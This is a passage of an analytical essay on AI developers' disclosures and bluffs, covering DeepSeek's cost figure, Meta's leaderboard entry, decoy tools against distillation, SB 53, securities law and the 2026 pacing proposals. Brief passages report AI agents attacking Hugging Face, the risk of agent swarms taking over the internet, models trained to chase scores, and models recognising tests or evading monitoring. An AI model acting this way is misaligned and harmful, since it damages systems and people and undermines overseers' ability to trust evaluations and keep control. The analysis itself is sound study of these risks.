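The Eagle complains that newspapers widely ignored GAO's finding that the Army had not rigged the fourth test. The complaint may be fair, but the article never mentions that GAO also found a plan to deceive the Soviets in the first two tests. A reader who knew only the Army's account would get a false impression, even though it quotes GAO accurately.

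### What a bluff does to the next claim

The more often Harrow bluffs, the less readers can trust its true claims. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that Harrow has any given capability. Harrow claims every capability it has and falsely claims 5% of those it lacks. Out of 100 possible capabilities, it claims the 20 it has and 4 of the 80 it lacks. Since 20 of its 24 claims are true, a claim raises the reader's belief to 83%. If Harrow instead falsely claims about 30% of those it lacks, it makes 24 false claims, and a claim raises the reader's belief to only 45%.

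Safety warnings lose credibility in the same way. Suppose 20 of 100 possible dangers are real, and power companies will pay for repairs only if they think a danger is more likely than not to be real. They would act on a warning from the first Harrow but ignore one from the second, even though both warn about every real danger.

Misdirection also makes reassurances less reliable. If one model in five is dangerous, and Harrow calls all the safe models and 5% of the dangerous ones safe, a model it calls safe has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If it calls half the dangerous ones safe, the chance rises to 11%.

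Readers don't know how often a developer bluffs, so they revise their estimate each time they catch a lie. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that Harrow bluffs 5% of the time when it lacks a capability, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it bluffs 30% of the time. A new claim then raises the reader's belief that Harrow has the capability from 20% to 77%. If the reader has already caught one lie, the same claim raises that belief to only 63%, and after two lies, to 50%. Harrow may have intended those lies for a foreign intelligence service, but regulators, allies and customers will also discount its next warning.

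Some of Harrow's staff know the truth, so the company has to persuade them to keep quiet, which is harder when more people worked on the result. A false public claim also shows employees that the company is willing to lie, so they may start to doubt what it tells them about safety.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In January 2025 many people accused DeepSeek of misleading the public about what its models cost. A month earlier, in its technical paper on V3, the model on which it built R1, DeepSeek had put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million. It based this on 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

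The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report said that its training cost figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out staff costs and the cost of buying the chips. Many news stories omitted these qualifications, attached the figure to R1, and compared it with the billions that American companies were spending. Nvidia's market value then fell by a record amount.

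Palmer Luckey, who founded the defence company Anduril, called DeepSeek's figure for V3's training cost "bogus". He accused DeepSeek's parent, a hedge fund, of promoting it to discourage investment in American AI, profit from falling share prices and hide sanctions evasion. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. The two figures are compatible, because SemiAnalysis counted all the equipment and DeepSeek counted one training run on some of it. In an essay that month, Amodei similarly argued that DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from that of American laboratories, and that V3's training cost roughly fitted the existing trend of falling costs.

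Outsiders can check whether the number is plausible. A common rule of thumb puts the calculations needed for training at six times the number of parameters in use, multiplied by the number of tokens. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for this stage, so each chip averaged about 340 trillion calculations a second. That is roughly a third of the chip's advertised speed at standard precision, which is ordinary.

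The figure was therefore probably true, and DeepSeek had stated its limits. Luckey offered no proof that DeepSeek intended to mislead. DeepSeek could have done more to correct the coverage, but a company is less responsible when careless readers misread a clear statement than when it writes one to confuse them. In September 2025, DeepSeek reported that R1 had cost $294,000 to train. That figure covered only turning V3 into R1, but some headlines again presented it as the cost of the whole model.

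### The Llama 4 leaderboard entry

Meta had more control over the misunderstanding it caused in April 2025. It released Llama 4 Maverick and announced that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The score put Meta second, behind Google.

Meta submitted to LMArena a version of its model tuned for conversation, which differed from the one people could download. A note in Meta's announcement disclosed the tuning, but LMArena said that Meta should have been clearer and that Meta's reading of the rules did not match what LMArena expected of developers. LMArena tightened its policy and tested the public version, which ranked around 32nd.

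Everything Meta said about the score was true, and it had labelled the model experimental. But anyone who used the ranking to choose a model, or to judge how close Meta was to Google, would have reached the wrong conclusion. Unlike DeepSeek's readers, they needed to know that there were two models.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, found that Meta had privately tested 27 model versions on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. Suppose 27 models are equally good, but luck typically moves each score by about 10 points. The best score will then be about 20 points too high on average, so a developer that publishes only that score misleads readers even though the score is real. LMArena disputed some of the study's findings.

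Meta also faced a rumour that it had trained Llama 4 on the test questions. Its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, called this simply untrue, and no good evidence has contradicted him, but the leaderboard affair made his denial harder to believe. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when Llama 4 was released, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that Mark Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun had left to start his own company by then, so he wasn't a neutral witness, but his account suggests that the score had misled Meta's chief executive.

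Meta was most likely trying to impress developers. There is no sign that it wanted to mislead foreign governments, though their analysts could have made the same mistake as everyone else.

### Decoys for copiers

Some developers have looked for ways to deceive only the people who copy their models. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. Programmers who read it reported a setting that would add descriptions of fake tools to the model's instructions. A company that used those exchanges for distillation, training its own model on them, would risk teaching that model to use tools that don't exist. The code shows that Anthropic built this decoy, but not whether it ever degraded anyone's model.

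*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani et al., 2025) describes a subtler method. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token from a list of likely ones. The method estimates how much each candidate would harm a student model trained on it, then makes the harmful ones somewhat more likely to be chosen. In experiments, students learned noticeably less from the altered text, but the original model lost some accuracy.

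Neither method requires the developer to say anything false in public, so neither makes its system card less trustworthy. The main danger is to honest users who receive the altered outputs. A safety tester could also draw the wrong conclusion about a model whose outputs contain decoys. A developer that uses decoys should therefore tell its evaluators about them and provide a version of the model without them.

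### California's ban on misleading statements

SB 53, the California law that requires frontier developers to report on their risks, also prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

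The ban doesn't apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. The law also lets developers redact the documents it requires to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. As far as those concerns allow, developers must describe what they removed and why, and they must keep the full text for five years. They may not replace the removed text with false statements.

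The ban is narrow. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. If Harrow falsely said that its model could not help build such a weapon, it would probably break the law. Exaggerating the danger could also break it. The law would not prohibit Harrow from lying about a mathematics score or its training costs. It would not have covered DeepSeek's V3 in any case, because it applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, about 30 times as many as V3 needed.

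Only California's attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million for each violation. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.96 billion, so the company took in $1 million about every eight minutes. The law's protection for whistleblowers may discourage lying more than the penalty does. It bars developers from punishing employees who work on the most serious risks for reporting a violation to the authorities.

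### What a listed company may say

Shareholders now pose a greater risk to Anthropic than SB 53 does. The company went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to WBUR's *Anthropic begins trading on the Nasdaq* (2026). Its value rose to around $2 trillion on the first day. At that value, a false claim about a model that moved the share price by 1% would change the company's value by about $20 billion.

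The main American rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, forbids false statements of important facts and half-truths that mislead because of what they leave out. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that this part of the rule doesn't cover pure silence. In the court's example, a child who ate a whole cake is silent if he doesn't tell his parents, but tells a half-truth if he says he had dessert. Harrow could therefore usually keep its 15 secret, but it would take a risk by publishing only the 70.

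A good reason for secrecy doesn't excuse lying to investors. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a company had publicly denied being in merger talks, and shareholders who sold before the merger sued. The court rejected the argument that the need to keep the talks secret made them unimportant to investors, and noted that the company could have said "no comment". An AI developer that lied to mislead Beijing would be in a similar position. Shareholders would have to prove that it meant to deceive or, in most courts, was reckless, but a company that knowingly published a falsehood could hardly claim not to know that investors would read it. The rules on share offerings provide for omitting classified information, but not for replacing it with false information.

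Liability for the prospectus is stricter. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, people who bought shares in the offering can sue over an important false statement or misleading omission without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic and its existing shareholders sold about 980 million shares, so such an error could cost up to $980 million for each dollar it took off the share price. The company could reduce that amount by showing that something else had caused the fall. Lawsuits matter more because ordinary shareholders can't replace management. The Tech Portal reports that the founders control 50.1% of the vote and that a separate trust elects four of the seven directors.

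These rules can also discourage a company from publishing something true. After OpenAI disclosed how well its models predict text, Zvi called on Anthropic to do the same, but acknowledged that it might not be able to because it was in the quiet period after its share sale. During this period, which he said would last until 14 December, companies avoid statements that might look like sales material from outside the prospectus. Investors might also ask why the prospectus had omitted the figure. Zvi, who isn't a securities lawyer, said he didn't know how serious the danger was. Microsoft, which has been a listed company for decades, published a score of 0.819 for one of its models on OpenAI's test. Outsiders can therefore infer very little from Anthropic's silence before 14 December, but rather more if it continues after that.

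Regulation FD limits private briefings by restricting "selective disclosure", which means telling some investors important news before others. If Anthropic tells a fund manager about an unreleased model, it may have to tell the public at the same time. The rule covers disclosures to market professionals and to shareholders who are likely to trade, but it exempts people who agree to keep the information confidential. Anthropic can therefore still brief a regulator or show METR an unredacted report, although anyone who traded on what they learned could face insider trading charges.

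Anthropic's statements about pacing show how carefully outsiders need to read what a listed company says. According to Zvi, Anthropic wrote in the registration document for its share sale that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". On the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required and would not give in to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, 2026).

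The two statements can both be true because the promise gives no speed or date, which would also make it hard to prove that Anthropic had broken it. The sentence in the registration document carries more legal risk if it is false, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic plans to keep going at full speed, because lawyers would have wanted it there whether or not the company intended to slow down.

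## Publishing results in order to change what others do

Anthropic's promise to pace its training would do more for safety if it also led rivals to slow down. A developer that wants this can publish a true result and hope that others respond, for example by delaying a training run or accepting a common limit. But the result may also help rivals or give them a reason to speed up.

### Persuading a rival with a fixed rule

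In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow worked out how far someone can influence a decision with honest evidence. In their model, one person chooses in advance what kind of evidence a second person will see but can't fake it, and the second person draws the correct conclusions from it. A prosecutor, for example, might choose which tests to order but have to show the judge the results.

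Suppose a rival will slow down only if it believes there is at least a 50% chance that Harrow, the fictional AI developer, will pause its next training run. The rival initially puts the chance at 30%. Before Harrow decides, it arranges for an outside evaluator to publicly report either "pause" or "continue". The evaluator will always report "pause" if Harrow is going to pause, and will do so three times in seven if Harrow isn't.

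In 100 such cases, Harrow pauses in 30, and the evaluator reports "pause" every time. Harrow continues in the other 70, and the evaluator reports "pause" in 30 of them. The rival therefore hears "pause" in 60 cases, and Harrow really does pause in half of those:

P(Harrow pauses | report of "pause") = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5

That is just enough to make the rival slow down. In the remaining 40 cases it hears "continue" and knows that Harrow won't pause.

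Half the "pause" reports are wrong, but the rival knows the rule and takes "pause" to mean an even chance that Harrow will pause. Out of 100 cases, it puts the chance at 50% in 60 and at 0% in the other 40. The average is 30%, which is how often Harrow does pause. The evaluator could also use only true statements, by certifying that Harrow satisfies a list of conditions met by every developer that is going to pause and by three in seven of the others.

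Suppose the rival gains 1 if it slows and Harrow pauses, loses 1 if it slows and Harrow doesn't pause, and gets 0 if it doesn't slow.

| What the rival hears | Cases in 100 in which it slows | Cases in which Harrow pauses too | Rival's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The full truth | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| The evaluator's report | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| "Pause", whatever the truth | 0 | 0 | 0 |

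The evaluator's report makes the rival slow down twice as often as full disclosure would, but leaves the rival no better off than if it had received no report. So, at least in the model, Harrow can change what a rival does without helping it.

The last row shows why the rule has to bind Harrow. Once Harrow has decided to continue, it would still like the evaluator to report "pause". If the rival suspects that Harrow can arrange this, its belief stays at 30% whatever the report, and it never slows. The rival also has to know the rule. If it thinks the evaluator reports "pause" in half the cases where Harrow continues, its belief rises only to 46%, which isn't enough to make it slow. Harrow would be wise to leave a margin. If the rule gave a wrong "pause" in only a quarter of the cases where Harrow continues, the rival's belief would rise to 63%, though it would hear "pause" in only about 48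 cases out of 100.

### What OpenAI's perplexity scores gave away

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's log-perplexity figures on 22 November 2026 with the stated aim of getting other developers to adopt the measure and then agree on limits based on it.

To calculate log-perplexity, a developer shows the model a text it hasn't trained on and records the probability *p* that the model gave to each token before seeing it. Over *N* tokens,

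log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%, its log-perplexity is about 1.03. Reversing the logarithm gives a typical probability of 36%, which is the geometric mean of the three. The table converts OpenAI's published values the same way, assuming they use natural logarithms, which are standard.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What Pachocki associated with it |
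|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (still to come) | About 50% | Further transformative abilities, which he couldn't name |

An increase from 37% to 47% would alarm only readers who knew what came with it, so the warning depends on the last column. Pachocki stressed that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He also thought that AI could conceivably produce an "avalanche" of pretraining advances as soon as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring would probably not keep up.

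He proposed that developers commit not to cross a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. His example of a milestone was a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS noted that he didn't set a first limit or a date.

Rivals also learned where OpenAI's progress had come from, as well as how fast it was. Zvi pointed out that OpenAI's scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of its progress in that period came after pretraining. Scores began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-6.2 scored far higher than GPT-5.2. Pachocki added in a footnote that AI had already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. A rival could conclude that it should use its own models to work on pretraining.

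OpenAI's post discloses almost nothing about method. It gives no model sizes, training data or architecture, and doesn't explain which ideas lowered the scores. A rival that wants to reach 0.70 knows that OpenAI considers it reachable, but has to work out how to do it.

The proposed limit creates a different risk, because developers who expect an agreement to stop at 0.70 have a reason to get below 0.70 before anyone signs it. Pachocki did not specify a number, which may have weakened that incentive but also gave rivals no definite limit to accept.

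Unlike the evaluator, Pachocki chose the measure and the test data after he knew the results, and he didn't promise to publish the next score if it was embarrassing. (He explained that he had picked OpenAI's own code because the company relied on it most.) Readers therefore have to allow for selection, as with any voluntary disclosure. A promise to publish every new base model's score within a month, good or bad, would have been closer to Kamenica and Gentzkow's model.

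### Why the scores are hard to compare

Pachocki acknowledged that developers train and test on different data. They also divide text into tokens differently, which can change the score even if two models predict equally well. Suppose two models read the same 1,000-byte file and each has a total prediction error of 250 nats, or about 361 bits. If one model divides the file into 250 tokens and the other into 300, they score 1.00 and 0.83 nats per token. Dividing the total bits by the number of bytes gives both models 0.36 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested that laboratories might need to switch to bits per byte.

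The same problem could affect OpenAI's own curve, because GPT-4o divides text differently from GPT-4. Zvi reported a concern that the curve might not correct for this. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worried that the curve's shape was an artefact of measurement. Zvi doubted this but thought it possible, because OpenAI had held back only a small amount of data for the test.

Some text is unpredictable even to a perfect reader, so the lowest possible score is above zero, but nobody knows what it is. An improvement from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the avoidable error if the lowest possible score is 0.60, but only 13% if it is 0.30. A limit of 0.70 could therefore be close to the best that pretraining can achieve, or far from it.

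### How other developers replied

Microsoft was the first to reply, and its response was favourable. Suleyman said Microsoft's score of 0.819 was close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, and promised to keep sharing the company's progress on a common test. Microsoft was the only competitor whose numbers could be compared directly with OpenAI's, because it had access to OpenAI's test data and divides text in the same way. By replying, Microsoft also revealed how far its model was behind OpenAI's best.

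Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing "More than Anthropic did!" and Ajeya Cotra of METR hoped other companies would follow. Nathan Calvin suspected, without inside knowledge, that METR had already seen equivalent figures in an unredacted document about Anthropic. He argued that the numbers couldn't be very commercially sensitive, since OpenAI had released its own. That goes too far, because OpenAI published them despite the cost. Still, once one company publishes, the others find it harder to explain why they can't.

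Anthropic published its loss curve on 4 December, although securities law seemed to give it a reason to wait until 14 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) described the publication as "responding in kind". The curve from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, runs from the first Claude model to models the company hadn't released. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's caution that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights.

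Google appears not to have published a curve or taken a position on the limits by early December. PYMNTS quoted Google DeepMind researchers' point that a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate, but this is a general remark about the measure and may not be a reply to OpenAI. No leading Chinese developer seems to have replied publicly either. Hindustan Times had questioned whether developers of open-weight models, which include most of the Chinese companies, would accept a cap.

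Chinese technology journalists emphasized different things in their responses. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* led with Kaplan's argument about how to limit AI. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) highlighted three powerful internal models in its headline. It reported that the unreleased models dated from August, September and November, and that the November one was significantly more capable than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. Kaplan had published the loss curve to discuss pacing, but a Chinese competitor could use it to estimate how far ahead Anthropic was.

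机器之心 also highlighted a statement that another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, made at almost the same time. He said that people tend to overestimate how much computing power Anthropic uses, and that it had trained most of the Claude models released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each, often far fewer. This may have been the most useful fact of the day for a Chinese developer short of chips, because it suggested the developer could build a frontier model with less computing power than it had assumed. Lawmakers could use it too, since SB 53's threshold may miss some models they care about.

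### Kaplan's case against the limit

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's openness but thought pretraining loss, another name for log-perplexity, was a poor basis for a limit on its own. His main reason was that reinforcement learning, which comes later, can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. He compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. IT之家 gives the figures for four OpenAI models:

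| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was considerably more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

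A limit could also change developers' behaviour for the worse. They might manipulate the measure once it mattered, or rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase a score or pursue the wrong goals. Kaplan noted that Anthropic's automated tests had found less misaligned behaviour in models with more pretraining. The misalignment score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He warned that this evidence was hard to interpret, because more capable models are better at recognising a test.

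Pachocki had already listed the omission of later training as a weakness, so he and Kaplan disagree mainly about how much it matters. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, quotes figures from SemiAnalysis that support Kaplan. They show pretraining's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power falling from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% by late 2026. But total computing power grew so much over that period that the 7% may be a larger amount than the 67% was. OpenAI's curve also improved fastest in 2026.

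Kaplan preferred a combination of measures. Developers would use capability benchmarks, test directly whether models can evade monitoring, track how much AI speeds up AI research, and host outside auditors. They would also wait a while before using a new frontier model to build its successor.

A rival looking for a reason to reject OpenAI's limit could quote Kaplan, which is a drawback of arguing about the measure in public. But Kaplan had to publish numbers to make the argument, and that improved the evidence.

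### Anthropic's figures on automated research

In September, Anthropic had published a different measure of its pace. It estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" still meant working under human supervision, and Anthropic disclosed that it had used its own models to make the ratings.

People can reasonably take the figure as a warning that humans are handing over work they need to understand to stay in control. A rival can just as reasonably take it as evidence that automating research works and that a company that doesn't do it will fall behind. An investor might conclude that Anthropic's research was getting cheaper.

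Anthropic had combined the two messages before. Its report *When AI builds itself*, published in June, said the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. The report also called for a way to slow or pause frontier development that outsiders could verify, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* considered that section the most significant. The report argued that a pause by one laboratory would only change who led. This is a fair argument for an agreement, but a company that wanted to keep racing could make it too.

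### Amodei's call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He hoped slowing down would give researchers "an extra year or two" to work on alignment before models reached critical levels of capability.

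His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, and governments would then seek an agreement that included China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

Readers disagreed about his motives. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed to the timing, since Anthropic had already filed confidential draft documents for its share sale. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described interpretations ranging from a marketing ploy to a proposal that didn't go nearly far enough. He also reported that Donald Trump had rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

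Amodei had given Chinese readers some grounds for that view. He also backed restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and measures against unauthorised distillation, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. He wanted democracies to keep the largest possible lead so that they could slow down without falling behind. An official in Beijing could fully accept the warnings about the danger and still conclude that America planned to slow down only after making sure China couldn't catch up.

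The plan also depends on how American officials judge that lead, and new results may not change their minds. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down comfortably, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that a sense of threat drives these decisions more than benchmark scores do. She writes that many Americans still believe China is catching up, even though Chinese models have trailed American ones consistently over the past year. The invented rival slowed down once its belief reached 50%, but if officials have no such threshold, a developer can't work out which result would persuade them.

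In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei acknowledged a conflict in Anthropic's strategy. The company tries to start a "race to the top", in which its good practices attract staff and push competitors to copy them. This works better if Anthropic leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi concluded that Anthropic induces others to race on both good practices and capabilities, and he was unimpressed by this trade-off.

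The second essay came with actions, which are better evidence of intent. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's two most recent launches, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, were 48 days apart. At that rate, Anthropic could use its newest model for this work about 70% of the time with a 14-day wait, but never with a 60-day wait.

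It is hard to tell how much these steps cost. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argued that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original schedule or would see when training began. It accepted that Anthropic had probably delayed something, because the company had reported the delay in its registration document, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The share price rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement, so investors evidently didn't think the delay was expensive, though some of the rise may have come from index funds, which had to buy the shares that day.

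### Did anyone change course?

To show that a disclosure changed what a person or company did, an observer would need to know what they had planned to do beforehand. The change would have to come after the disclosure and require them to give something up, and there should be no better explanation for it. Four changes in late 2026 can be judged this way.

| What changed | Evidence that a disclosure caused it | Other explanations |
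|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agreed to host embedded evaluators | Sam Altman made the pledge just after Amodei's first essay | Altman said OpenAI had been discussing pacing for weeks, and its own agents had attacked Hugging Face |
| Microsoft published a score | It used OpenAI's test and said it was supporting OpenAI's initiative | Its score looked respectable beside a recent OpenAI model |
| Anthropic published its curve | Kaplan said he was responding to OpenAI | He also wanted to argue against the proposed limit |
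| Anthropic delayed pretraining | It publicised the delay eight days after OpenAI's post | It had already reported the delay on 26 October |

The case that OpenAI's post changed what others did is strongest for the two publications. Neither company had been expected to release such figures that month, and both referred to OpenAI when they did, so OpenAI's disclosure seems to have prompted theirs. The post can't have caused Anthropic's delay, because Anthropic had decided on it about a month before the post appeared.

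None of the four shows a company slowing down because of another's results. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that, a few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI could become. But a proposal is easy to make, and the two companies had discussed pacing all autumn, so they might well have released their plans on the same day anyway.

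Counting delays across the industry wouldn't show whether a warning changed what developers did, either. Suppose ten developers read a warning and three of them postpone a training run in the next three months. If one developer in five postpones a run in any three-month period for ordinary reasons, there is a 32% chance that at least three would have done so without the warning. A disclosure might also succeed by stopping a rival from speeding up, in which case outsiders would see no change.

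Embedded evaluators could help measure a warning's effect, because they can see plans that the public can't. Before Harrow publishes a warning, METR could record when each rival intends to start its next training run and how much computing power it has set aside. Harrow could also state whom it expects to influence, and how. If a rival then postponed its run by three months and its internal documents cited the warning, that would be good evidence that the warning worked. METR would still have to check that a chip shortage hadn't caused the delay, and the rivals would have to trust METR with some of the plans they most want to hide from each other.
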